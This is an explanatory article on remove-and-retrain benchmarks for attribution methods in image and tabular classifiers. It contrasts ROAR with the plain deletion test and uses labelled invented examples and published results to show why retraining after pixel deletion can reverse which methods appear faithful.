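# Remove-and-retrain benchmarks for feature-importance methods, and why retraining after deletion changes the verdict

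## What is a feature-importance method, and how can it be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

Remove-and-retrain benchmarks test feature-importance methods, also called attribution methods. These methods score how much each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) mattered to a machine-learning model's output. An engineer might use one to find out why a model fails, and a doctor might use one to check which part of a scan led a model to its diagnosis. Dozens of methods exist, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on the same predictions. The median rank correlation between the methods' outputs was below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods put the features in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

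Anyone who wants to rely on an attribution method needs a way to tell a good one from a bad one. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which deletes the features that a method scores highest, trains a new model on the altered data, and measures its accuracy. ROAR was a response to an older test that skips the retraining and needs less computation. The argument for retraining depends on how attribution methods work and on what happens to a model when parts of its input are removed.

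### Classifiers and attribution maps

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Most of the research on this topic concerns image classifiers built as neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic units. Training adjusts the numerical weights in those layers until the network correctly labels most of a large collection of example images. Given an image $x$, the trained network computes a score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$ and predicts the class with the highest score. Accuracy is the share of test images, not used in training, that the network classifies correctly.

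An attribution method takes the trained network, one image and one class, and returns a number for each pixel. Arranged in the shape of the image and coloured by size, these numbers form an attribution map, or heatmap. The simplest method is the gradient, which scores a pixel by the slope of the class score with respect to that pixel:

$$e_i = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A large value means that a tiny change in pixel $i$ would change the class score a lot. Gradient maps look noisy, with bright specks all over the picture. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggested in *SmoothGrad* that this happens because the gradient changes sharply between images that a person cannot tell apart, so its value at any single point means little.

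The gradient can also be zero for a feature that affects the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives the only feature a score of zero, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

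Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slopes along the straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input, and multiplies the result by the distance travelled:

$$e_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The reference input, called a baseline, represents the absence of any feature. For images it is usually an all-black picture. In the one-variable example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the scores of all the pixels add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$. The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. A black pixel does not differ from a black baseline, so the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ sets its score to zero, however much the classifier depended on it.

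*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backprop, which changes how the gradient is calculated. The ordinary calculation works backwards from the class score through the network's layers. Many of the units in those layers are ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The ordinary gradient stops at any ReLU that output zero for the image. Guided Backprop also stops it at any ReLU where the signal coming back is negative, so only positive influences get through. The resulting maps are sharper, but they are no longer true gradients of anything the network computes.

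Three further methods are wrappers, which can go around any of those above. Let $g(x)$ be the map that some base method produces. SmoothGrad adds random noise $\eta_j$ to the image, computes a map for each of $J$ noisy copies, and takes the average:

$$e = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} g(x + \eta_j)$$

SmoothGrad-Squared squares every score before averaging, which replaces $g(x+\eta_j)$ in the formula with $g(x+\eta_j)^2$. Hooker and colleagues describe it as an unpublished variant that is the default in SmoothGrad's public code. VarGrad, which *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines alongside SmoothGrad, takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean. The mean of a set of squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad give nearly the same number for a pixel whose noisy scores average to about zero.

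Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern at each position in the picture. Grad-CAM weights each grid $A^k$ by the average gradient $\alpha_k$ of the class score with respect to it, adds the grids up, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

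The resulting map is small and has to be enlarged to the size of the image, so it can mark regions but not single pixels.

### Signed scores and magnitudes

Only some of these methods can produce negative scores, and this difference affects which pixels count as "most important" when the scores are sorted.

| Method | Possible scores | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | positive or negative | a slope can run up or down |
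| Integrated Gradients | positive or negative | contributions to the total can cancel |
| Guided Backprop | positive or negative | the blocking happens at the ReLUs, and the weights of the first layer can still flip the sign |
| SmoothGrad | positive or negative | it averages signed scores |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | zero or above | squares are never negative |
| VarGrad | zero or above | variances are never negative |
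| Grad-CAM | zero or above | the final step removes negative totals |

If three pixels have scores of +0.9, +0.1 and −0.8, the third ranks last by signed value but second by magnitude. The right order depends on what a negative score means, and for photographs it often means very little. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a ball that would have a positive gradient if it were white on a dark background and a negative one if it were dark on a bright background. The ball matters equally in both pictures, but a signed ranking would put the dark ball at the bottom.

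Published definitions differ on whether to keep the gradient's sign. Many users discard it by taking the absolute value or by combining a pixel's three colour channels into a single length. Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad as an average of absolute values, whereas the original averages signed slopes. Hooker and colleagues tested the signed version.

### The missing answer key

We can't check an attribution method's output against a known right answer, the way we can check a medical scanner's readings against what surgeons later find. As Hooker and colleagues point out, if we knew what was important to the model, we wouldn't need to estimate it.

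Early work judged the maps by eye. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and checked whether the bright pixels sat on the object, and whether a map for "monkey" highlighted the monkey but not the spoon next to it. Other researchers compare the map with a box drawn by a person around the object. Both approaches assume that the classifier uses the same parts of the image a person would, but it may not. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe a classifier that recognises cars by the highway in the background. The correct map for this classifier highlights the highway, but a box-based test would give that map a low score.

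A feature-importance method should be judged on faithfulness, which is how well its attributions reflect what the model relied on. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how well the attributions match human expectations. An attribution can be plausible without being faithful, so its appearance is weak evidence for or against its faithfulness.

Some checks on faithfulness partly get around the lack of a known right answer. One is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and see whether the map changes, as it should if it depends on what the network learned. Sarpong and Commey report that Guided Backprop's maps stay visually similar after this change, which is serious evidence against the method. They add that passing the check proves little, since a map can depend on the weights and still be uninformative. Another check is to plant an artificial clue in the training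 data, confirm that the model uses it, and see whether the attribution method finds it. This creates a known right answer, but only for the planted clue.

Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from side effects of altering the data. They instead listed axioms, properties that any sensible method should have. One is that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. Integrated Gradients satisfies this axiom, unlike the plain gradient. Axioms can rule out methods, but a method that satisfies them may still rank the pixels of a real photograph badly.

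### The deletion test

The most common empirical approach is to delete the features that a method ranks highest and measure how much the model's performance drops. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) turned this into a general procedure for image classifiers. They divided each image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and ranked the patches by attribution score. Starting with the highest-ranked patch, they replaced one patch at a time with random values and recorded the network's score for the class it had originally predicted, without retraining the network. They stopped after 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image.

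This order of deletion is called most-relevant-first. The reverse order, least-relevant-first, starts from the lowest scores, and if the method is good, the model's output should barely change for as long as possible. Whatever replaces the deleted input is called the fill value. Samek and colleagues used random noise, while much of the later work uses a flat average colour.

Many later versions of the deletion test measure accuracy instead of the class score, but the logic is the same. In this invented example, a classifier labels 80% of intact test images correctly, and two attribution methods, A and B, produce the following results.

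| Share of pixels deleted | Accuracy, method A | Accuracy, random order | Accuracy, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 52% | 71% | 74% |
| 20% | 35% | 60% | 66% |
| 30% | 24% | 48% | 55% |
| 40% | 18% | 37% | 45% |

The middle column shows the random baseline, which is the accuracy that remains after the same share of pixels is deleted at random. This is unrelated to the baseline image in Integrated Gradients. Accuracy falls much faster under method A than under random deletion, which is usually taken to mean that A found the pixels the classifier relied on. Accuracy falls more slowly under method B than under random deletion, so B's top-ranked pixels appear to matter less than randomly chosen ones.

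To reduce each curve to one number, Samek and colleagues average the fall over all steps, including step zero:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \Big\rangle$$

Here $f$ is the class score, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ deletions, $L$ is the number of deletions, and the angle brackets mean an average over images. A larger value is better. The same formula applied to the accuracies in the table gives 38.2 percentage points for A, 20.8 for random order and 16.0 for B.

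The experiment covered 5,040 images from each of three data sets. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which splits the class score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels, gave the best results. Gradient maps did poorly, and on one data set, SUN397, they fell below the random baseline. The same classifier gave better gradient results on photographs from MIT Places, the source of its training images. Samek and colleagues attributed the difference to the SUN397 pictures falling outside the range of images the network had been trained to handle.

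### Lost information or strange pictures

The deletion test rests on the idea that overwriting a pixel removes information, and information has an exact measure. The mutual information between a feature $X$ and the label $Y$ is the average amount by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

$H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, measured in bits. If half of all images show cats and half show dogs, a pixel that is black in every cat picture and white in every dog picture carries 1 bit about the label. A pixel that follows this rule 90% of the time carries about 0.53 bits, and one whose colour is unrelated to the animal carries none.

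Mutual information is a property of the data alone, whereas faithfulness concerns a particular network. A pixel may carry a full bit of information that the network ignores, perhaps because another pixel carries the same bit. A deletion test can measure faithfulness only if accuracy falls because the network has lost information it was using.

Scores might also drop because the network met nothing like the altered images in training, an objection Sundararajan and colleagues raised in 2017. As Mucsányi and colleagues note, machine-learning models work well when new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and usually much worse when they do not. A difference between the distributions of the training and test data is called distribution shift, and the deletion test creates one by design. Sundararajan and colleagues thought the problem less serious for linear and logistic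 models, which, unlike deep networks, are too simple for a missing feature to cause strange interactions.

Comparison with the random baseline does not remove the difficulty. Both columns of a table like the one above involve the same number of deleted pixels, but the holes have different shapes. One method may cut out a compact block while another scatters thousands of specks, and one kind of damage may disrupt a network far more than the other for reasons unrelated to what the deleted pixels showed. Hooker and colleagues' main complaint against the test was distribution shift. A photograph full of flat grey holes is unlike anything in an ordinary training set, and a network can misclassify it even when every pixel that identifies the object is still there. In the invented example, randomly deleting a fifth of the pixels lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 points, and the test cannot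 separate the drop caused by lost information from the drop caused by the holes.

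## How does a remove-and-retrain benchmark work, step by step?

ROAR trains a new network on images with the pixels already deleted. Because every training image has flat grey holes in it, the network can learn to ignore the holes. Any drop in accuracy on test images with the same kind of holes should then reflect information that the deletions removed.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues first presented the idea in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, at a 2018 workshop in Stockholm. The fuller version, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, appeared at NeurIPS in December 2019. It added an experiment on artificial data and a discussion of how to interpret each possible result.

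### The procedure

The original experiments used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, and three collections of photographs. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images of all kinds of objects, Food 101 has 75,750 images of food, and Birdsnap has 47,386 images of birds. For each collection and each attribution method, the steps are as follows.

1. Train a network on the intact training images and save its weights.
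2. Run the attribution method on every training image and every test image. The scores refer to the class that the saved network predicts, whether or not that class is correct.
3. Sort the pixels of each image by score, from the highest down.
4. Choose a deletion level *t*. In every image, replace the top *t* percent of pixels with the per-channel mean, which is the average red, green and blue value. Leave the labels alone.
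5. Train a new network of the same architecture on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
6. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until there are five networks, each from a different random start, and average their accuracies.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 for *t* = 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

Step 4 turns each pixel $x_i$ into

$$\tilde{x}_i = (1 - m_i)\,x_i + m_i\,c$$

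where $c$ is the mean colour, and $m_i$ is 1 if the pixel is among the top $t$ percent of its own image and 0 otherwise. The full set of ones and zeros for an image is its mask. Samek and colleagues' deletion test removed square patches, but ROAR removes single pixels, wherever in the image they happen to lie.

Let $A_t(g)$ be the average accuracy at level $t$ when method $g$ supplies the ranking. The best method is the one with the lowest $A_t(g)$, and a method beats chance if

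$$A_t(g) < A_t(\text{random})$$

Comparisons are meaningful only at the same level of deletion. With no pixels deleted, the new networks should match the original apart from small differences between training runs, and with every pixel deleted, they have nothing to learn from. Hooker and colleagues point out that nobody knows how far accuracy should fall between these extremes, because that would require knowing each pixel's true importance.

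Training is repeated five times to account for chance variation, which turned out to be small. When 90% of ImageNet's pixels were deleted at random, results varied by ±0.13 percentage points. But all five networks learn from the same altered images, whose masks come from a single saved network. The repetitions therefore don't measure how much a method's ranking would change if the original network had started from different random weights. A NeurIPS reviewer of Hooker and colleagues' paper suggested checking this, arguing that a method whose rankings differ widely between two such networks is not even consistent with itself.

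### One ranking for all levels

In the original version of ROAR, each deletion level starts from the intact images and the ranking made in step 3, and each trains its own new networks. The network trained at 10% therefore doesn't supply the ranking for the deletions at 30%. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows this in pseudocode, which computes the attributions before the loop over deletion levels and trains a new model inside the loop.

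For example, an invented image has ten pixels with these scores: A 0.1, B 0.9, C 0.0, D 0.4, E −0.6, F 0.2, G 0.7, H −0.1, I 0.3 and J 0.05.

| Level | Pixels replaced by the mean colour | Pixels still visible to the new network |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | B | G, D, I, F, A, J, C, H, E |
| 30% | B, G, D | I, F, A, J, C, H, E |
| 50% | B, G, D, I, F | A, J, C, H, E |
| 70% | B, G, D, I, F, A, J | C, H, E |
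| 90% | B, G, D, I, F, A, J, C, H | E |

Each set of deletions contains the one before it only because all the sets come from the same ranking. E is the last feature left because it has the most negative score. If the ranking used magnitude instead, E would come third and would already be gone at the 30% level.

A chained procedure called recursive feature elimination predates ROAR. Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002) described it in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*. They wanted to find a handful of genes that could serve as a diagnostic test, using measurements of thousands of genes from only a few dozen patients. Their method trains a classifier, ranks the genes by the squared weight each one receives, removes the lowest-ranked gene, and trains again on the rest. Repeating this until no genes remain produces a complete ranking, with the last genes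 removed at the top. On colon cancer data, four genes chosen this way were enough for 98% accuracy, compared with 86% for an older method that scored each gene separately.

ROAR uses the same cycle of deleting and retraining as recursive feature elimination, but to judge existing rankings rather than produce one. Recursive feature elimination also differs in removing the least important features first, and in removing the same genes for every patient. Hooker and colleagues cite it as related work but object that it does not scale to images, since it would need a new round of training for every pixel. This objection is a little strict, because Guyon and colleagues allow removing several features per round to save time, at some risk to accuracy. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) built a version of ROAR for text that recomputes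 the ranking after each round of deletions.

### Text and tables

Outside image classification, the main change is the fill value. For text, Madsen and colleagues replace each top-ranked token (a word or part of a word) with a special placeholder token. Deleting the tokens would shorten the text, and length carries information unrelated to the attribution method. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) applies ROAR to tabular data and to models that predict a number. It replaces removed values with the column's average for continuous data and its most common value for categorical data. It measures prediction error instead of accuracy, so a higher result is better for the method.

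Some versions for tables also change the ranking. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for tabular data, averages the scores over all training rows:

$$\bar{r}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_{i,j}$$

Here $r_{i,j}$ is the score of column $j$ in row $i$. The result is one ranking for the whole table, so every row loses the same columns. A deleted column then holds a single constant value, so it can't help the new model. This is closer to ordinary feature selection than to the image version, where each picture has its own mask. A pixel position that is blank in one picture may be visible in the next, and the pattern of blanks could itself reveal something about the label. The averaged version also can't test whether a method explains individual rows correctly, because a method could get many rows wrong and still put the columns in the right order on average.

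### Two rankings that ignore the model

ROAR includes two control rankings, which go through the same steps as the attribution methods but don't depend on the network. One ranks pixels at random. The other uses a Sobel filter, an edge detector that calculates how sharply brightness changes at each point, so outlines score high and smooth areas such as sky score low.

Hooker and colleagues treat these controls as the minimum that any attribution method should beat. Unlike the controls, every method they tested uses the network's trained weights. If those weights help at all to locate the important pixels, deleting a method's top-ranked pixels should lower the new network's accuracy more than deleting random ones. On a graph of accuracy against deletion level, a good method's curve therefore lies below both control curves.

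The random control is needed because a fall in accuracy means little by itself. Almost any large deletion lowers accuracy somewhat, but neighbouring pixels tend to look alike, so a network can lose many of them at random and still do well. The Sobel control is needed because a method might beat random deletion only by marking the outlines of objects, which requires no knowledge of the network.

The shape of the deleted area still affects accuracy after retraining. Song and colleagues compared deleting scattered random pixels with deleting one randomly placed rectangle of the same total area, and the rectangle lowered accuracy much more. A method that marks compact regions may therefore score better than a baseline of scattered random pixels partly because of the shape of the area it deletes.

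### Keep-and-retrain

Keep-and-retrain uses the same ranking but reverses step 4, keeping the top $t$ percent of pixels and replacing all the others. The other steps stay the same. Higher accuracy is now better for the method, because it means that the pixels it ranked highest are enough to recognise the object. Hooker and colleagues called this KAR, and Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) call it KEAR in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*.

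A cut at any point in the ranking divides an image into two parts. ROAR trains on the lower-ranked part and keep-and-retrain on the higher-ranked part. In the ten-pixel example, if the cut comes after the third pixel, ROAR trains on the seven pixels from I to E, and keep-and-retrain trains on B, G and D. Hooker and colleagues label their keep-and-retrain results by the share of pixels kept, while Cai and colleagues label theirs by the share removed.

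Random deletion gives the same result in both tests, since keeping a random tenth of the pixels is the same as deleting a random nine-tenths. Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet figures for the two tests are nearly identical, at 63.60% and 63.53%. An attribution method, however, can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose a bird's beak and tail are each enough to identify the species, and a method gives high scores only to the beak. The method does well on keep-and-retrain because the beak is enough, but not on ROAR, because the tail is still there after the beak is deleted. According to Cai and colleagues, a method must find all the features relevant to the task to do well under ROAR, while keep-and-retrain requires only that the features it picks be influential.

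Hooker and colleagues put keep-and-retrain in an appendix and concluded that it was poor at telling methods apart, because the accuracies all fell within a narrow range. Cai and colleagues dispute this because the 2018 comparison mixed methods that give signed scores with methods that give only magnitudes. They argue that this widened the differences under ROAR and made keep-and-retrain look weak by comparison. In their own experiments, which used only methods with signed scores, keep-and-retrain did separate the methods.

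### How to read the result

Hooker and colleagues set out what each outcome of ROAR could mean.

| Accuracy after retraining | Possible cause | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| It falls | The deleted features were very likely informative to the original model | The ranking is good |
| It holds | The model had no use for the deleted features | The ranking is poor, and ROAR works as intended |
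| It holds | Another feature carries the same information | Several deletion levels are needed to detect this |

The second row includes features that carry information in a form the model can't use. Suppose a machine fails when its temperature is either too high or too low. A linear model can only treat a higher temperature as always better or always worse, so temperature may be useless to it even though the failures depend on it. Ranking temperature first for this model is a mistake, and ROAR gives no credit for it because the new model is also linear. This is one reason step 5 keeps the architecture the same. A more flexible new model could use temperature, so deleting it would lower accuracy and reward the mistake.

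For the third row, Hooker and colleagues expected the curve to stay flat while at least one copy of the information remained, and to drop sharply once the last copy was gone. But the result at a single level can't distinguish the second row from the third. Madsen and colleagues therefore say that the original, unchained ROAR supports only two conclusions. If accuracy is below the random baseline by a statistically significant margin, the method is faithful to some degree. Otherwise, its faithfulness is unknown.

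Hooker and colleagues also describe an extra step for models that don't use every feature. Some training techniques, such as L1 regularisation, push the weights of many features to exactly zero. If two columns are identical and the model uses only the first, a faithful method gives the second a score of zero. When ROAR deletes the first column, the retrained model uses the second instead, so accuracy holds and the faithful method gets a bad result. Blanking out the unused columns before retraining prevents this. Hooker and colleagues held that ordinary deep networks don't need this step, because every feature contributes to their predictions.

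A full ROAR result is a curve for each method, and the curves of two methods can cross. The NeurIPS reviewer who suggested comparing rankings from two networks also asked for a single number, such as the area under the curve, while conceding that it would hide some of the detail. *AGOP-IxG* uses that area, for deletions of up to 50%. Madsen and colleagues measure the area between a method's curve and the random one, and divide it by the largest value it could have:

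$$\frac{\int \big[A_t(\text{random}) - A_t(g)\big]\,dt}{\int \big[A_t(\text{random}) - A_{100}\big]\,dt}$$

$A_{100}$ is the performance when every feature is masked. It can be well above zero, because a model with no features to use can still predict the most common class. If average accuracy across the levels is 60% for random deletion and 45% for the method, and $A_{100}$ is 10%, the score is (60 − 45)/(60 − 10), or 0.3. Random deletion scores 0, and a method that leaves a higher average accuracy than random deletion gets a negative score.

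## Why does retraining change the verdict?

The deletion test and ROAR can use the same ranking, deletion levels and altered test images. They then differ only in whether the original network or a retrained one classifies those images. Any gap between the two accuracies therefore comes from retraining, apart from small chance differences between training runs.

### Splitting the drop in two

Let $A_0$ be the original network's accuracy on intact images, and $D_t(g)$ its accuracy after method $g$'s top $t$ percent of pixels have gone. As before, $A_t(g)$ is the accuracy of the newly trained networks at the same level. The drop that the deletion test measures is then the sum of two parts:

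$$A_0 - D_t(g) = \big[A_0 - A_t(g)\big] + \big[A_t(g) - D_t(g)\big]$$

The first bracket is the surviving loss, which remains after retraining. The second is the recovered loss, which retraining reverses. The deletion test scores a method by the sum of the two, while ROAR uses only the surviving loss.

The sizes of the two parts can be very different. Hooker and colleagues' original network classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When they deleted 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, not far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Networks trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. In percentage points:

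$$76.68 - 0.5 = (76.68 - 63.53) + (63.53 - 0.5)$$
$$76.18 = 13.15 + 63.03$$

Retraining recovers all but about 13 of the 76 lost points. A photograph therefore retains far more useful information after 90% of it has been deleted than the deletion test alone suggests, and the retrained accuracy puts a lower limit on how much. Identifying one of 1,000 equally common classes takes $\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$ bits. By Fano's inequality, a standard result linking error rates to entropy, a classifier can be right 63.53% of the time only if the images carry at least 5.4 of those bits. Low accuracy after retraining would not prove that the information is missing, because the network might have failed to learn how to use it.

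The split also shows how a method can beat random deletion on one test and lose to it on the other. A method's lead over random deletion in the deletion test is

$$D_t(\text{random}) - D_t(g) = \big[A_t(\text{random}) - A_t(g)\big] + \big[R_t(g) - R_t(\text{random})\big]$$

where $R_t$ is the recovered loss. The first bracket is the method's lead under ROAR. It can be negative while the total is positive, as long as the method's deletions cause enough extra damage of the kind that retraining repairs. The invented example from the first section can be extended to illustrate this. Its classifier started at 80%, and the figures below are for 20% of pixels deleted, with made-up accuracies after retraining.

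| Ranking | Accuracy, original network | Accuracy, retrained | Surviving loss | Recovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 35% | 74% | 6 | 39 |
| Random | 60% | 70% | 10 | 10 |
| Method B | 66% | 68% | 12 | 2 |

The deletion test ranks method A first, random deletion second and method B last. ROAR reverses the order. Deleting method A's pixels badly disrupted the original network, but the rest of the image contained most of the same information, which a retrained network could learn to use.

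Hooker and colleagues justify retraining with two conditions for a fill value to count as uninformative: it must occur in the data the network learned from, and it must be unrelated to the correct label. Training on the altered images meets the first condition but does not guarantee the second, because an attribution method may delete pixels in different places for different classes.

### Sixteen features with a known answer

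Photographs offer no independent way to check which test is right. Hooker and colleagues therefore built an artificial data set in which they knew which features carried information about the label. Each example has 16 features, generated by

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

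Here $z$ is a random number whose sign determines the label. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ sets how strongly each feature reflects $z$, and only its first four entries are non-zero, so only four features are informative. All 16 features share the noise $\eta$ in proportions set by $\mathbf{d}$, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ adds a little separate noise to each. Hooker and colleagues drew $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ once for the whole data set, and drew $z$, $\eta$ and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ again for every example, all from standard normal distributions. A linear rule can solve the task, so they used a least-squares model, which picks the weights that minimise the squared prediction error.

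They then compared three rankings: a random one, the correct one, with the four informative features at the top, and the reverse of the correct one. The reversed ranking deletes all 12 uninformative features before any informative one. This is the worst possible order, so a sound test should give it a bad score.

Without retraining, accuracy fell fairly quickly under the worst ranking, so the deletion test made that ranking look reasonably good. With retraining, accuracy held until 12 of the 16 features (75%) were gone, which left only the informative ones. Of the two tests, only ROAR put the three rankings in the right order.

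This is good evidence that a deletion test can reward a ranking for deleting features that carry no information about the label. The experiment is also a favourable case for ROAR because the relationships are linear, the model can solve the task, and "important" means "informative about the label", which may not be the right meaning.

### The same comparison on photographs

Hooker and colleagues ran both tests on ImageNet with three attribution methods (the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop). Without retraining, accuracy dropped steeply as the top-ranked pixels were deleted, so all three methods seemed to have found pixels that the network needed. With retraining, most of the accuracy came back, and deleting the top-ranked pixels reduced accuracy less than deleting random ones. The table separately shows the loss that remained after retraining at the 90% deletion level.

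| Ranking | Accuracy after retraining | Surviving loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 13.15 |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 9.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 8.48 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% | 6.30 |

A larger accuracy loss after retraining is better for the method, so random deletion does better here and at 30%, 50% and 70% deletion. The only exception is 10%, where Guided Backprop does slightly better than random.

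At high deletion levels, the original network's accuracy hardly differs between rankings. Random deletion of 90% leaves it at 0.5%, so even a perfect method could lower it by only another half a point. Retraining raises the random baseline to 63.53%, so a good method could lower accuracy well below that baseline, but the three methods did not.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result from an independent experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. When pixels were ranked by Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop or DeepSHAP (which estimates each pixel's contribution using a formula from game theory), retrained accuracy did not drop until 70% of them had been removed. Removing pixels ranked by other methods did lower accuracy, so retraining does not compensate for every deletion.

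Retraining helps a network only if the altered image still contains something to learn from. Song and colleagues compared deleting scattered pixels with deleting a single rectangle. At 90% deletion on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, the retrained networks reached 61.95% accuracy with scattered holes and 5.33% with one block, which can remove the whole bird.

### Is the surviving loss all lost information?

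Sarpong and Commey call ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it explicitly controls for distribution shift. That control is its main advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that the accuracy loss that remains after retraining measures only lost information.

The ImageNet figures suggest that lost information may not be the only reason accuracy falls after retraining. Deleting the first 10% of pixels at random lowered accuracy by 4.03 points, but deleting a further 80% lowered it by only 9.12 more. If lost information were the only cause, the first deletions should do the least harm per pixel, because nearly every missing pixel still has intact neighbours. None of Hooker and colleagues' altered versions of ImageNet gave an accuracy above 73.96%, even when they kept the top-ranked 90% of pixels. On Birdsnap and Food 101, by contrast, the best altered versions came within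 half a point of the accuracy on intact images.

So about 3 of the 13 points of accuracy still lost on ImageNet after retraining may be a fixed loss from working with the altered data. One possible cause is that Hooker and colleagues prepared the training images with the preprocessing normally used at test time, before deleting any pixels. Training usually shows a network many random crops of each picture, which improves its accuracy. Whatever the cause, a fixed loss applies to every ranking and cancels out when a method is compared with random deletion at the same level. It matters only to someone who reads the 13 points as a measure of how much the deleted pixels contributed to accuracy.

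### What does retraining recover?

The recovered loss is harder to interpret because a new network can improve in several ways. The simplest explanation is that the loss was an artefact of unfamiliar holes, which stop doing damage once a network has been trained on them. But the new network may also learn to use remaining features that the old one did not use, or pick up clues to the label from the pattern of the holes. One NeurIPS reviewer of Hooker and colleagues' paper asked whether any experiment separated the effect of the change in distribution from the effect of removing information. None of the paper's experiments fully did.

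When pixels are deleted at random, the mask doesn't depend on the image, so the holes can't reveal the label. The 63 points recovered on ImageNet must therefore come from the model adapting to the holes, making better use of the remaining pixels, or both.

A cut-down version of the 16-feature data set shows how better use of the remaining features can work. Suppose there are only three features:

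$$x_1 = 0.2z + \eta + 0.1\varepsilon_1, \quad x_2 = 0.1z + \eta + 0.1\varepsilon_2, \quad x_3 = \eta + 0.1\varepsilon_3$$

The label is again the sign of $z$. The third feature contains only noise, but it is the same noise that drowns out the signal in the other two. The best linear rule is almost exactly $x_1 - x_3$, which cancels $\eta$ and leaves $0.2z$ plus a little separate noise. The second feature gets a weight close to zero. For data like these, the accuracy of a linear rule is

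$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the rule's output and $z$. This gives about 80% for the best rule.

We delete $x_3$ by replacing it with its mean, zero. This reduces the old rule to $x_1$ alone, so the shared noise returns and accuracy falls to about 56%. A model retrained on the first two features uses roughly $x_1 - x_2$, which also cancels the shared noise but keeps only half as much signal, and reaches about 70%. Retraining therefore recovers 14 of the 24 points lost in the deletion test, leaving a loss of 10 points.

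Those 14 points are not an artefact. The old model depended on $x_3$, and the new one recovered part of the loss by using $x_2$, which the old one had almost ignored. Statisticians call a feature like $x_3$ a suppressor variable. It has no relationship with the label, but it helps a model remove noise from features that do have one. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure varies with age, so a model may need to know a patient's age to judge whether a reading is high.

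The 12 uninformative features in Hooker and colleagues' experiment can play the same role. They share the noise $\eta$ with the informative ones, so a least-squares model can reduce its error by giving them non-zero weights. Deleting them then lowers the original model's accuracy because it used them to cancel some of the noise. After retraining, the model can cancel most of the noise with the four informative features alone. The "worst possible" ranking is therefore the worst guide to which features carry information about the label, but not necessarily to which features the original model relied on.

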